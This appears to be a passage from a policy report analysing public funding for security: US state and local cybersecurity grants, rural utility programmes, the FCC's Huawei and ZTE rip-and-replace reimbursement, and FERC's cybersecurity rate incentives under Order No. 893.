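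Less than two years after signing the agreement to apply the penalty, DKG drew the opposite lesson. It said the results showed that positive incentives work and that hospitals had improved so much that Germany no longer needed the penalty. The survey can't support that conclusion either, because hospitals knew the penalty was coming and may have worked faster to avoid it. If hospitals expect appeals to drop a penalty to succeed, the next one will influence them less.

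DKG's complaint about running costs is more persuasive. The grants bought technology, but hospitals have no lasting source of money to operate and update it. An unpatched security system can become useless much faster than a port's fire boat. DKG (2026) also cited an expert report that found serious weaknesses in hospitals' cybersecurity and physical security, among other areas, and estimated that preparing hospitals for a military conflict would take about €15 billion of investment. The estimate is based on a far more demanding standard than the 2020 law aimed at, and it was put forward by DKG, whose members would receive the money.

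## Cybersecurity grants for states, localities and rural utilities

Like the German hospitals, many small towns and rural power companies have trouble with running costs, and they also have no security staff. The US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021 created two programmes to help them. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program offered $1 billion over four years, mostly for local governments. The Department of Energy's Rural and Municipal Utility program had $250 million over five years for small electricity suppliers.

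The first programme funds public bodies, such as counties, towns and school districts. The second covers city-owned utilities and rural electric cooperatives, which are private non-profit companies owned by their customers.

### How the state grants work

Congress set the yearly totals in advance at $200 million for 2022, $400 million for 2023, $300 million for 2024 and $100 million for 2025. States don't compete for the money. According to GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025), each state, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia get at least 1% of each year's total, and four smaller territories get 0.25% each. These minimums add up to 53%, so more than half of the money is divided without regard to population. Tribes get a small share, and the formula divides the rest half by total population and half by rural population.

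In 2023 the minimum for each state was $4 million, or nearly $7 per person in a state of 600,000 people and 10 cents per person in a state of 39 million. A minimum makes some sense because writing a statewide security plan costs a small state nearly as much as a large one. But the formula doesn't account for how likely a place is to be attacked or how weak its defences are. Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that reviews the projects, until September 2024 to study a formula based on risk. CISA drafted a study, then changed its method and missed the deadline.

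A risk formula would be harder to write for computers than for ports. Officials can name the ports with the most cruise passengers, but a criminal who scans the whole internet for unpatched servers may attack a village as readily as a city.

A state must set up a planning committee and write a cybersecurity plan with 16 required elements before it can spend its share. The committee approves the plan and helps decide which projects come first. CISA staff use a checklist to note the page on which the plan addresses each element, and they help the state fill any gaps. This kind of checklist reveals missing elements, but a vague plan can still pass.

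A state can get its first grant without a plan if it will use the money to write one or to deal with an imminent threat. Since 2023, projects have also had to work towards a list of basic practices, including multifactor authentication, encryption, backups and an end to default passwords. Recipients have until the end of the four-year grant period to start on these.

The state must then pass at least 80% of the grant to local governments within 45 days, with a quarter reserved for rural communities. It can give local governments cash or, if they consent, buy services for them. Nobody may use the money to pay a ransom or to replace funds that a state or town had already budgeted.

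### A match that rises every year

The act made recipients pay 10% of the cost of their projects in 2022, 20% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. If the federal grant is *G* and the match rate is *m*, the recipient pays *mG*/(1 − *m*). Suppose a state gets exactly 1% of the total each year:

| Fiscal year | Federal grant | Match rate | State and local share | Own money per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
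| 2022 | $2 million | 10% | $222,000 | 11 cents |
| 2023 | $4 million | 20% | $1 million | 25 cents |
| 2024 | $3 million | 30% | $1.29 million | 43 cents |
| 2025 | $1 million | 40% | $667,000 | 67 cents |

Over four years, the state and its towns contribute about $3.2 million to match $10 million in federal money. The match rate quadruples over that period, but the amount they contribute per federal dollar rises sixfold. States that applied as a group would have a match rate ten percentage points lower each year, although none of the seven applicants whose files GAO examined had done so.

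A falling federal share is supposed to make recipients gradually less dependent on the grant. When a grant ends, a recipient that was paying a share *m* of the total must spend 1/*m* times as much to continue the same work. With a 10% match, that is ten times as much. A council might just be able to afford the increase with a 40% match, which is two and a half times as much.

A high match requirement can drive away the towns with the least money. Suppose the federal government offers ten towns $90,000 each. With a 10% match, each town adds $10,000, and together they buy $1 million of security. With a 40% match, each must add $60,000. If the four poorest drop out, the other six buy $900,000 of security with $540,000 of federal money. The government then gets $1.67 of security for each dollar it spends, up from $1.11, even though the four poorest towns get nothing.

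An oil company that refuses to pay half the price of a port fence probably doesn't value the fence very much, but a town that can't raise $60,000 may value the security as much as its neighbours do.

GAO interviewed officials from seven states and two territories, and six of the nine had trouble with the match. Officials from one said that smaller communities, unlike larger ones, struggled to take part because they could not afford it. Another state could not meet even the 10% match for 2022 and got waivers for both 2022 and 2023. GAO approached 13 states and territories and only these nine agreed to talk, so the proportion may not hold nationally.

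A waiver solves the problem only if towns can count on getting it. One official did not know whether local bodies could pay their share for 2024 if DHS refused the state's request. A state can also pay the match for its poorest towns, which spares them the expense and still gives the state some reason to limit costs. An official told GAO that their state could cover some of the match but could not pay for all the security that towns needed.

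### What the money bought

By August 2024 DHS had released about $172 million for 839 projects in 33 states and territories. That was less than a third of the $600 million Congress had provided for 2022 and 2023. The types of project, as GAO sorted them, were:

| Type of project | Projects | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several types combined | 333 | $75 million | $225,000 |
| Equipment upgrades | 187 | $22 million | $118,000 |
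| Network monitoring | 43 | $22 million | $512,000 |
| Risk assessments | 94 | $20 million | $213,000 |
| Training | 69 | $15 million | $217,000 |
| Contractors | 34 | $8 million | $235,000 |
| Authentication | 43 | $4 million | $93,000 |
| Everything else | 36 | $6.6 million | $184,000 |

Most of this work was basic, with towns replacing ageing firewalls, buying hardware tokens for logging in and sending staff on courses. The smallest category had a single project, which gave a city about $8,000 for software to control who could log in to what. Only 11 projects, worth about $1.25 million, were purely for responding to or recovering from attacks, although some of the combined projects may have covered that too. If criminals lock a town out of its files, a tested backup could be more useful than a better firewall.

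Spending started slowly. All seven applicants in GAO's sample filed progress reports for 2023, but none reported any progress, because they had not yet submitted projects or had not spent the funds. Eight of the nine groups of officials had struggled with the first year's application. In one state the grants specialist left, and the replacement had trouble getting access to FEMA's system because it allowed only one person per state to submit applications. Losing one administrator would have little effect on a large company, but for a recipient short of staff, the time needed to apply is much like an additional matching requirement.

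One official told GAO that many local projects would not have been possible without the grant, which implies high additionality. If a project would not have happened otherwise, *A* equals one divided by the federal share, or 1.1 for a 2022 grant and 1.7 for a 2025 one. But the official was speaking for a recipient, and while the claim is plausible for a village with no security budget, it is much harder to believe of a big city that replaces its firewalls every few years anyway.

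GAO checked whether DHS had followed the law in distributing the money and concluded that it had. It did not test whether the grants made anyone safer. At a May 2026 hearing, Representative Andy Ogles said taxpayers were owed an answer on "whether the outcomes match the investment", according to IAPP's *US states urge Congress to renew cybersecurity grants*.

A formula grant leaves no rejected applicants to compare with the winners, so Mello's method for police grants would not work between states. Dranove and colleagues' method for hospitals might work, because the 1% minimum gives small states far more per person than large ones, for reasons unrelated to how fast their security was already improving.

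That test needs a consistent measure of security. The programme used to require one, an annual self-assessment called the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, which DHS told Congress in 2024 had helped establish a baseline. FEMA dropped the requirement in July 2026, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026), though it may impose another assessment later. Towns' assessments of their own security are not ideal evidence, but a break in the series makes it harder to learn anything from the first four years.

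### Small electric utilities

The Rural and Municipal Utility program addresses a similar shortage of money and staff at utilities that run part of the power grid. (The same act also created federal rate incentives for utilities' security spending.) Security has large fixed costs, and a small utility has few customers to share them. A $200,000 monitoring system would cost a cooperative with 15,000 members about $13 per member, while a $1 million system would cost a utility with 1.5 million customers about 67 cents per customer.

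The act opened the programme to rural cooperatives, utilities owned by local governments, and investor-owned companies that sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. It gave priority to utilities with limited cybersecurity resources, those whose equipment matters to the reliability of the wider grid, and those that supply critical defence sites. A utility with limited resources may be unable to afford protection that its own customers would want. In the other two cases, much of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as a neighbouring utility or a military base.

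A cooperative's customers are also its owners, so they suffer in any local blackout and have more reason than distant shareholders to pay to prevent one. If a grant crowds out money the cooperative would have spent anyway, members get the saving as lower bills or better service. This is less objectionable than a grant that raises an oil company's dividend, but neither improves security.

Spread over roughly 900 cooperatives and 2,000 public utilities, $250 million comes to about $17,000 a year each for five years. The Department of Energy therefore had to choose between helping a few utilities a lot and finding something cheap enough to give to many. The programme could use three kinds of help:

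| Form | What the utility gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Cash for reaching a stage, such as completing a plan | May reward work the utility would have done anyway |
| Technical assistance | Time with experts, assessments and training | Does not pay for equipment or permanent staff |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | Money for an agreed project and budget | Needs staff to apply, keep accounts and report |

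A prize suits a utility with few IT staff because it involves less paperwork than a grant and the utility doesn't have to account for each purchase. But utilities that already have good security staff may submit the best applications. The Department of Energy's first such prize, the Advanced Cybersecurity Technology 1 Prize of 2023, was meant to reduce this problem by dividing nearly $9 million in cash and technical help among three stages. Utilities first committed to improving their security, then planned the improvements, then carried them out. They could enter without a finished plan and got help writing one.

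Technical assistance, like the police advice in Merseyside, helps recipients who would not know what to buy. But when a control room runs on software that its maker no longer updates, an expert can only recommend a replacement, and someone still has to pay for it.

Grants can pay for that replacement, but they add administrative work. The act addressed the staffing problem here too, by letting a non-profit organisation apply in partnership with at least six eligible utilities, so that one competent grants office can do the paperwork for all of them.

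### Shared services or separate grants

The same reasoning applies to security itself. Watching a network day and night takes about five analysts, since a week has 168 hours and people need holidays. If each analyst costs $120,000 a year, a town would pay $600,000 for its own team. If 100 towns shared the team, and connecting each town cost another $5,000, each would pay $11,000. Even if the shared team had to be three times as large to handle all the networks, each town would pay $23,000.

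American local governments already had a shared service of this kind. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, provided free monitoring and other help to 18,000 organisations, including schools, police forces, public hospitals and utilities. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the federal government has withdrawn part of MS-ISAC's funding. Dividing $300 million a year equally among those 18,000 organisations would give each less than $17,000, enough to employ a $100,000-a-year analyst for two months.

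The requirement to pass 80% of the money to local governments has pushed many states to share security services. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) describes "whole-of-state" strategies, in which a state extends its security support to local governments, universities and private organisations. Some states in GAO's list of projects planned to scan towns' networks repeatedly and tell the towns which weaknesses to fix first. Monitoring projects cost on average more than four times as much as equipment upgrades, possibly because states bought monitoring for many towns at once, though GAO did not break the figures down that way.

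The case for sharing rests mostly on this arithmetic, and nobody in these programmes has compared towns that got a shared service with similar towns that got cash. Sharing also has drawbacks. A scan can show that a village's server needs an update, but somebody in the village still has to install it. An intruder who gets into the shared provider may reach every member. All the members also depend on one budget, so 18,000 organisations had reason to worry when the federal government cut its support for MS-ISAC.

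Grant rules can also get in the way. FEMA at first banned recipients from spending the grants on MS-ISAC services. Its July 2026 guidance allowed them to buy individual services, but not to pay membership fees that bundle several together, because FEMA could not tell whether the price of a bundle was reasonable. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, however, tells local governments that the grants can pay for membership too. FEMA's concern about prices is fair, but bundling is how a shared service keeps its costs down, and towns with no security staff are the least able to choose the right services individually.

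It would make sense to share the services every town needs, such as monitoring, scanning and training, and keep grants for local problems, such as an old control system at a waterworks. Some states could do both under the existing rules.

### When the grants end

All nine groups of officials who spoke to GAO raised concerns about paying for projects after the programme ended. One said small towns might be "deciding between spending on paving roads or cybersecurity practices". Another said many local bodies had no other source of money for security. Seven planned to turn to other FEMA grants, but five of the seven said the money would not be enough. One group's main alternative, the Homeland Security Grant Program, had just been cut by 10%.

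How long the protection lasts depends on what the grant bought. A written plan or a disabled default password costs little to maintain. A monitoring contract ends when the town stops paying. A firewall still runs without updates but becomes less useful over time, and the town may keep trusting it. At least one state refused to consider local applications that did not explain how the town would keep its project going. This rule is a good way to prevent waste, but like the matching requirement, it favours places that already have money.

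The programme's original four years of funding ended in September 2025. Congress has since extended its legal authority more than once. StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025) reported that the November 2025 extension kept the programme authorised until the following January but provided no money for new grants. A further extension ran to September 30, 2026. Each grant lasts four years, so states can keep spending earlier awards, but an extension without new funding does not help towns that missed those rounds.

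In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year. Industry groups had already proposed $4.5 billion over two years, according to StateScoop, which works out to nine times the programme's average annual budget each year. Money alone would not have stopped every attack. Nevada, for example, traced a major attack on its state government to an administrator who unknowingly downloaded malware from a fake website.

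The House passed a bill in November 2025 to continue the programme through 2033, but Quinlan reported the following September that it had not advanced in the Senate. The autumn stopgap spending bill extended several other cybersecurity measures to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reported that technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress in November to reauthorise the grants.

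The utility programme's funding schedule ended a year after the state programme's. The 2021 act funded it in five annual instalments, the last for the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) continues programmes funded by the ordinary 2026 spending acts but contains no sixth instalment for small utilities.

The Senate's own bill for the state grants would have provided $300 million for fiscal 2026, with the federal government paying 60% of the cost of a single state's projects and 70% of a group's. The match would have stayed at its highest level for towns that had already struggled with 10%. According to PolicyRisk's *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Reauthorization Act*, the bill extended the programme only to September 30, 2026, so the Senate would now have to change that date for the bill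 to have any effect.

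## Paying telecom carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment

The federal government told small American telecom carriers to remove Chinese equipment from their networks. It set up a fund to reimburse them, but at first the fund could cover only about 40% of the cost. Unlike towns in the state cybersecurity programme, the carriers did not know in advance what share they would have to pay.

On June 30, 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telecom industry, designated the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE as national security threats. From that date, carriers could not use money from the Universal Service Fund, a federal subsidy that many rural carriers rely on, to buy or maintain either company's products. In March 2020, Congress had created the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program, usually called "rip and replace", to pay for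 removing equipment that carriers had already installed.

The removal order covers carriers that draw on the Universal Service Fund or accept reimbursement. According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021), Huawei argued that the FCC could order removal only as part of a voluntary exchange for reimbursement. The FCC answered that both kinds of funding were voluntary, so a carrier could avoid the order by giving up both. In practice, many carriers had little choice. NTCA, an association of rural broadband companies, said that losing universal service money would be a "crushing burden" for small carriers.

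### What the programme pays for

A broadband provider can apply if it has ten million customers or fewer and obtained its Huawei or ZTE equipment by June 30, 2020. Carriers with up to two million customers get their money first, followed by schools, libraries and health care providers that run their own networks, and then everyone else.

Carriers can claim for new equipment, the removal and destruction of the old equipment, engineers, lawyers and their own staff's time. The FCC pays for a comparable replacement but not for bigger upgrades. Since nobody sells exact copies of old equipment, a comparable replacement can include a 4G mobile network that is ready for 5G. Santel, a small cooperative, wanted to replace four wireless transmitters with fibre-optic lines to 850 customers. The FCC said it would generally treat fibre as an upgrade, so a carrier that chose it could claim only what a wireless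 replacement would have cost. It also refused to pay for customers' phones made by companies other than Huawei and ZTE, even if the phones might not work on the new network.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young helps the FCC check claims. Reviewers compare each claim with a catalogue of typical prices, read the invoices and ask the carrier for anything missing. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) counts 57,743 claims by late May 2026 and classes fewer than 0.1% of payments as improper. That is a good record on paperwork, but a carrier with a valid invoice may still have paid more than it needed to.

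In return, a carrier must remove all its Huawei and ZTE equipment within a year of its first payment and promise not to buy any more, even with its own money. It must also report its progress every 90 days and its spending twice a year, allow inspections, and certify the result at the end. A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem after a warning may have to repay everything and may lose access to other FCC programmes.

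### A $3 billion shortfall

In September 2020, the FCC published an estimate of $1.837 billion for removing and replacing the equipment, based on a survey of carriers. Three months later Congress provided $1.895 billion. Carriers then applied for $5.6 billion, of which the FCC approved $4.98 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025).

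The survey went to carriers eligible for universal service money, so it missed some that later applied. Congress had also raised the size limit from two million customers to ten million, but this explains little of the gap, because carriers below the old limit accounted for $4.70 billion of the approved costs. Some carriers may also have estimated their costs more generously once there was money to claim.

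The FCC gave each of the smaller carriers 39.5% of its approved costs. A carrier with a $10 million project got $3.95 million and had to cover the other $6.05 million. That share was larger than the half that private firms pay for port security projects, and the carrier had much less freedom to withdraw. The FCC had made the removal order conditional on Congress providing some money, even if it didn't cover the full cost. PhoneArena's *FCC says that 40% of rural carriers need more money* quotes the FCC as telling carriers that they still had to remove all the equipment "notwithstanding this funding shortfall".

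The FCC might have got more security out of the $1.9 billion by concentrating it. It originally planned to pay first for each network's core, the central systems that control the rest, because replacing those might reduce the risk most. Mediacom, a cable company, supported paying for the core first. USTelecom, an industry association, said that Congress expected the FCC to treat applicants within each group equally. The FCC still saw nothing wrong with its original reasoning, but concluded that Congress's new priorities did not allow the plan. Equal percentages were fair to the applicants, but most received only part of the money for work that would have little value until it was finished.

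Carriers reported worse progress as 2024 went on. The April figures below come from the FCC's (2024) letter to Congress, and the November figures come from MeriTalk and the Competitive Carriers Association's *Statement by CCA President & CEO Tim Donovan* (2024).

| | April 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers' reports naming the shortfall as an obstacle | 64% | 72% |
| Carriers unable to finish without more public money | Nearly 40% | 50% |
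| Extensions granted so far | 64 | 139 |
| Extensions due at least partly to the shortfall | 52 | 118 |

There is some evidence that the shortfall did real damage. In Next TV's *‘Rip and Replace’ Shortfall Could Be Dire for Rural Broadband*, the Competitive Carriers Association warned in 2023 that some companies were having to "rip" but not "replace". By December 2024, the association was reporting that some carriers had already shut down parts of their networks in places where no other company offered service. Its statement doesn't include the number of customers who lost service, and it was lobbying for the money at the time. Carriers also had good reason to blame the shortfall, since doing so could win them an extension and might persuade Congress to pay.

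In its letter, the FCC also said that old and new equipment did not always work together in a half-replaced network, and that suppliers might move on to customers who could pay. Delay also raised the cost. A consulting firm pointed out that the estimates were in 2021 prices. One carrier told the FCC that partial funding had held up its planning, permits and contracts, and that restarting would take more time.

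### Progress after full funding

In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repay it by auctioning radio frequencies. The June 2026 auction drew winning bids of $3.572 billion, and the FCC has repaid the loan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The public still paid for the equipment, since the government could have spent the auction money on something else.

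In April 2025, the new money raised the smaller carriers' funding to 100% of their original cost estimates. Level 3 Communications, a bigger company that had previously received nothing, got the remainder, which covered about 30% of its costs. The smaller carriers got a new deadline of May 8, 2026.

Most smaller carriers missed the deadline. By June 15, 2026, they had certified that the work was complete for 53 of their 126 applications (42%), and only 12 applications had completed the final paperwork. *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC gave 26 companies more time in May and another four in June. The FCC had granted more extensions by late September, according to *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026).

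Carriers also faced obstacles other than the funding shortfall. In the latest progress reports, about 35% of carriers had trouble getting equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15% were short of workers, 15% blamed the weather and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites. The earlier underfunding may have caused some of these problems. Carriers that might have spread their work over several years all got their money in the same spring, with the same deadline, and then competed for the same equipment and crews.

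By the end of May 2026, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the original estimates. It is too early to tell whether the work is costing less than expected, because carriers have at least 120 days after their deadlines to submit their last bills, and the biggest projects may be the slowest.

### What carriers would have done anyway

The programme has a much clearer starting point than a port or transit grant. Each application lists the Huawei and ZTE equipment in the carrier's network, and the removal order took effect only because Congress provided money. In 2003, by contrast, port grants paid for measures that the law required with or without a grant. This difference suggests that the removals would not have happened without the programme, but it does not establish that for every removal.

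But network equipment wears out. The FCC expects most of this equipment to last around ten years, and the newest eligible items were almost six years old by the May 2026 deadline. Suppose a carrier bought a $10 million network in 2018 and would have replaced it in 2028. If the government pays $10 million for a new one in 2026, the public has paid to remove the old equipment two years early, and the carrier has avoided a large bill in 2028.

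The carrier might well have chosen another supplier in 2028 even without the programme, because it could no longer spend universal service money on Huawei or ZTE. So with each year of delay, more of the programme's money went on replacements that were due soon anyway. But a poor carrier might have kept its old network running well past ten years, and NTCA stressed that its members had "razor thin margins".

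Carriers that replace their networks can claim the price of new equipment, though the FCC could have deducted something for the age of the old equipment. It had said it would consider paying only what the old equipment was still worth if a carrier shut down a network without replacing it. A deduction for age would have saved public money, but small carriers would have had to cover the difference, which they might not have been able to afford.

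### Cost control

The government pays a carrier the actual cost of the work or the amount the FCC has allocated to it, whichever is smaller. With an allocation of $10 million, a carrier pays nothing whether the work costs $8 million or $9 million, so it gains nothing by negotiating the lower price. It has a reason to limit costs only when they approach $10 million, a figure based on its own estimate. By contrast, a bus company with a grant that covers half its costs saves 50 cents of every dollar it cuts from the bill.

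The FCC knew that estimates could be too high. Its catalogue mostly used list prices, before discounts. In 2021 the FCC argued that inflated estimates would do little harm because it would pay only for actual costs. In June 2022 it found many applications seriously deficient, usually because they lacked an adequate estimate or supporting documents, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel's Update on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*.

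That argument holds when there is enough money for everyone, but fails in a shortage. Suppose two carriers each need $10 million of work, but one asks for $10 million and the other asks for $12.5 million. If each receives 39.5% of its request, the honest carrier gets $3.95 million and the other gets $4.94 million. Both can spend their whole allocation on real equipment and produce real invoices, so only the review before approval could catch the inflated request.

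The funding shortfall gave carriers a strong reason to economise, because they had to pay for everything above 39.5% of the estimate. The effect was similar to requiring carriers to provide a match of about 60%, and many projects stalled, as they did under the port grants.

Overheads are harder to control than equipment costs because a project manager's time has no obvious price. In March 2026, partly in response to its inspector general, the FCC told carriers to keep detailed records of these costs. Six months later, in *Wireline Competition Bureau Clarifies Reimbursement Eligibility of Costs* (2026), the FCC agreed to reimburse reasonable administrative work done after the removal deadline, such as preparing final claims. Nobody objected, but the named commenters were carriers, their associations and consultants who manage the projects. The FCC turned down some requests, including one from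 Mediacom, which had left the programme and wanted to rejoin to claim these costs.

### Checking the work

Removal of Huawei equipment is easier to verify than the security of a hospital or a town, because an inspector with access to the equipment room can see whether the equipment is still there. In May 2026, the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing access to two sites.

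Equipment is harder to check once it has been removed. Utah Broadband agreed to pay $11,000 after it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. That is a small sum for a company in a programme with an average approved application of almost $40 million, but the threat of having to repay a whole grant is much more serious.

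The inspection also covers only the risk from Huawei and ZTE equipment. Applicants promise to consult a federal cybersecurity framework, but a carrier could remove all of that equipment and still use weak passwords on its new network.

### Rewarding risky purchases

A carrier that bought from Huawei to save money can get a new network at public expense, while a competitor that paid more for a safer supplier gets nothing. This makes the purchase cutoff important. The original law excluded anything obtained on or after August 14, 2018. Congress later moved the date to June 30, 2020, so the programme also covers purchases made after US officials had begun warning about these suppliers.

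The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, said the earlier date would be "inequitable" because carriers had not known in 2018 that there would be a reimbursement programme. NTCA added that some carriers were tied into contracts and could not have removed the equipment without prohibitive costs. The FCC said the wording of Congress's amendment required it to adopt the later date, and that this date would also help remove newer equipment from the networks. It allowed claims even for equipment that carriers had bought but never switched on.

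The Rural Wireless Association's point is a good answer to the charge that carriers took a risk because they expected a bailout, since nobody had offered one yet. It doesn't settle whether the programme is fair to their competitors, or how carriers will behave next time. They may take more risks if they expect somebody else to pay for the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. Public help for wealthy AI companies raises the same concern.

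If the FCC designates another supplier, its rules would allow reimbursement for equipment bought up to 60 days after the designation becomes final, as long as Congress provides the money. That gives a carrier less reason to avoid a cheap supplier that is likely to be banned. But a carrier that remembers waiting almost three years for the other 60% of its costs might decide the discount isn't worth it.

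## Utility rate incentives and tax credits

The Huawei programme could at most reimburse a telecom carrier for the money it had spent. An electric utility's regulator can sometimes let it charge customers for the cost of a security measure plus a profit. The 2021 infrastructure act, which also created the grants for small rural utilities, required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to offer such profits as an incentive. FERC regulates wholesale electricity sales and the lines that carry power between states.

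Governments have also offered tax credits for security. With either a tax credit or a utility rate incentive, the firm picks its own project and no agency has to distribute money.

### How a utility makes a profit

Most owners of power lines have no competitors, so a regulator limits what they can charge. In simplified form, a utility may collect each year

revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (*r* × rate base)

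The rate base is the value of the utility's investments, such as lines and substations, that customers have not yet paid off. The allowed return, *r*, covers interest for lenders and profit for shareholders. If the utility spends $3 million on training, customers pay back that amount and shareholders gain nothing, but if it spends the same on a substation, customers pay it back gradually, plus a return on the unpaid balance.

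Utilities therefore have a reason to prefer equipment to services whenever *r* is higher than their cost of raising money. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this bias in 1962. The bias matters for computer security because much of the cost is staff time, monitoring contracts and subscriptions. A utility that switches from buying software to renting it loses the return, even if the rented version is safer.

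FERC allowed utilities to treat some security expenses as if they were equipment. The utility records the expense as a "regulatory asset", adds it to the rate base and recovers it over several years with a return.

### Order No. 893

FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023), usually called Order No. 893, sets the rules for cybersecurity rate incentives. To qualify, an investment must be voluntary and materially improve the utility's cybersecurity. Eligible expenses include training, labour, network monitoring and rented software.

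FERC published a list of investments that it presumes will improve security, though opponents can try to show that one would not help a particular utility. The original list had two items, membership of the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (a Department of Energy scheme for sharing threat information) and internal network monitoring, which looks for intruders already past a utility's outer defences. For anything else, the utility has to prove the benefit, using evidence such as a recommendation from the FBI or CISA.

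A utility can add eligible expenses to its rate base for up to five years and write off each year's expenses over up to five more. It can add the expense of belonging to an information-sharing programme with no time limit. Every June, the utility must report what it bought and show that the money did not go on routine work it was already doing.

These reports show whether a utility made its purchases but not whether they worked. Rural electric cooperatives asked FERC to check the effect on security. FERC refused because of the burden and because nobody can know which attacks a defence has deterred. The 2021 act also mentioned performance-based rates, but FERC found no good way to measure performance. Paying utilities for having few incidents could encourage them to look less hard for intruders.

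### What the incentive is worth

Suppose a utility spends $3 million on monitoring, writes off the cost evenly over five years and earns 10% on each year's opening balance.

| Year | Opening balance | Written off | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0 million | $0.6 million | $0.30 million |
| 2 | $2.4 million | $0.6 million | $0.24 million |
| 3 | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | $0.18 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $0.6 million | $0.12 million |
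| 5 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $0.06 million |
| Total | | $3.0 million | $0.90 million |

Customers pay $3.9 million instead of $3 million. If shareholders put up only half the money, they receive $0.45 million of the return, before legal costs, and lenders receive the rest.

Even that overstates the gain, because the utility waits for money it could otherwise have collected immediately. If raising money costs the utility 10% a year, the return only makes up for the delay and the incentive is worth nothing. At 8%, the whole arrangement is worth about $150,000 in today's money.

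The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents household customers, objected that spreading out the cost would make people pay more over time. FERC replied that customers also benefit from paying later. Both are right, and whether a household is better off depends on what it would pay to borrow the same money.

The eligible sum may also be much smaller than $3 million. Most utility computer systems serve the whole company, but FERC's incentive covers only the part charged to the rates it regulates, which utilities usually calculate from transmission's share of wages. If that share is 10%, only $300,000 of the monitoring system qualifies, and shareholders would get $45,000 over five years. FERC estimated that the paperwork would cost $7,280 for the application and $3,640 for each annual report. An application and five reports would therefore cost $25,480, more than half of the $45,000, even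 if nobody challenged the application.

### The bonus that FERC dropped

The draft version, FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2022), included a second incentive that would have let a utility earn an extra two percentage points (200 basis points) on the shareholder-funded part of an eligible investment. FERC argued that security projects are small compared with power lines, so they would need a higher bonus than usual to influence a utility's decisions.

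The bonus on $3 million of equipment, half of it paid for by shareholders, would have been worth $90,000 over five years. Opponents pointed out that some security programmes are much bigger. One group of utilities cited more than $137 million of investment by Duke Energy. If all of that had qualified on the same terms, Duke's customers would have paid about $4.1 million extra.

Two transmission companies, AEP and ITC, wanted a bonus on everything a utility owns instead. AEP suggested that half a percentage point might be enough. For a utility with a $5 billion transmission network, half of it paid for by shareholders, that would cost customers $12.5 million a year, possibly several times the cost of the security measures. But a bonus based only on the cost of those measures is too small for a big utility to notice.

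FERC dropped the 200-basis-point bonus from the final order. It said that expenses make up a large part of security spending and that letting utilities earn a return on them was enough encouragement.

### No applicants by September 2024

FERC had expected 50 applications a year from about 1,669 eligible utilities. The order took effect in July 2023, and nearly 15 months later not one utility had applied, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). The law firm gave four explanations:

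- Most eligible projects cost only a few million dollars, so the return is too small to matter.
- The prequalified list has only two items.
- Opponents can challenge an application, and a full hearing could cost more than the incentive is worth.
- Power companies that sell at market prices can't use the incentive unless they switch to rates based on their costs, which would require expensive new accounts.

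The small return is the most convincing of these reasons, because it also makes the legal costs matter more. A longer list would save a utility some argument, but $45,000 still wouldn't be worth pursuing. Transmission owners had also raised concerns about secrecy. A utility has to describe its defences to apply. It can keep sensitive details confidential, but it might reasonably prefer not to write them down for anyone.

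It is unclear whether any utility has applied since. A FERC notice (2026) on the paperwork its security rules require mentions incentive filings as a separate category but gives no number for them.

Willie Phillips, who later chaired FERC, warned in 2022 that anything less than the original proposal would probably not be enough to make utilities act. The lack of applicants is consistent with his warning, though the bonus would have added so little to a $3 million project that it might not have changed the result.

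Commissioner James Danly, who voted against the final order, called it a "tepid response" to Congress. He objected to the loss of the bonus and to the exclusion of more than 2,500 companies that sell at market prices. FERC answered that these companies could move all their sales to cost-based rates. That answer is weak because few companies would give up market-based pricing to earn a small return on security software. A better reason for the exclusion was that a generator able to sell at market prices and also bill customers separately for its security would have an advantage over competitors that had to cover the cost themselves.

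### Paying extra for prudent conduct

RTO Insider's *FERC Reluctantly Proposes Cybersecurity Incentives* said FERC made the 2022 proposal because Congress had directed it to. Many state regulators and consumer advocates were also unenthusiastic. They asked why customers should pay utilities a profit on sensible security spending when utilities can normally recover the cost from them already.

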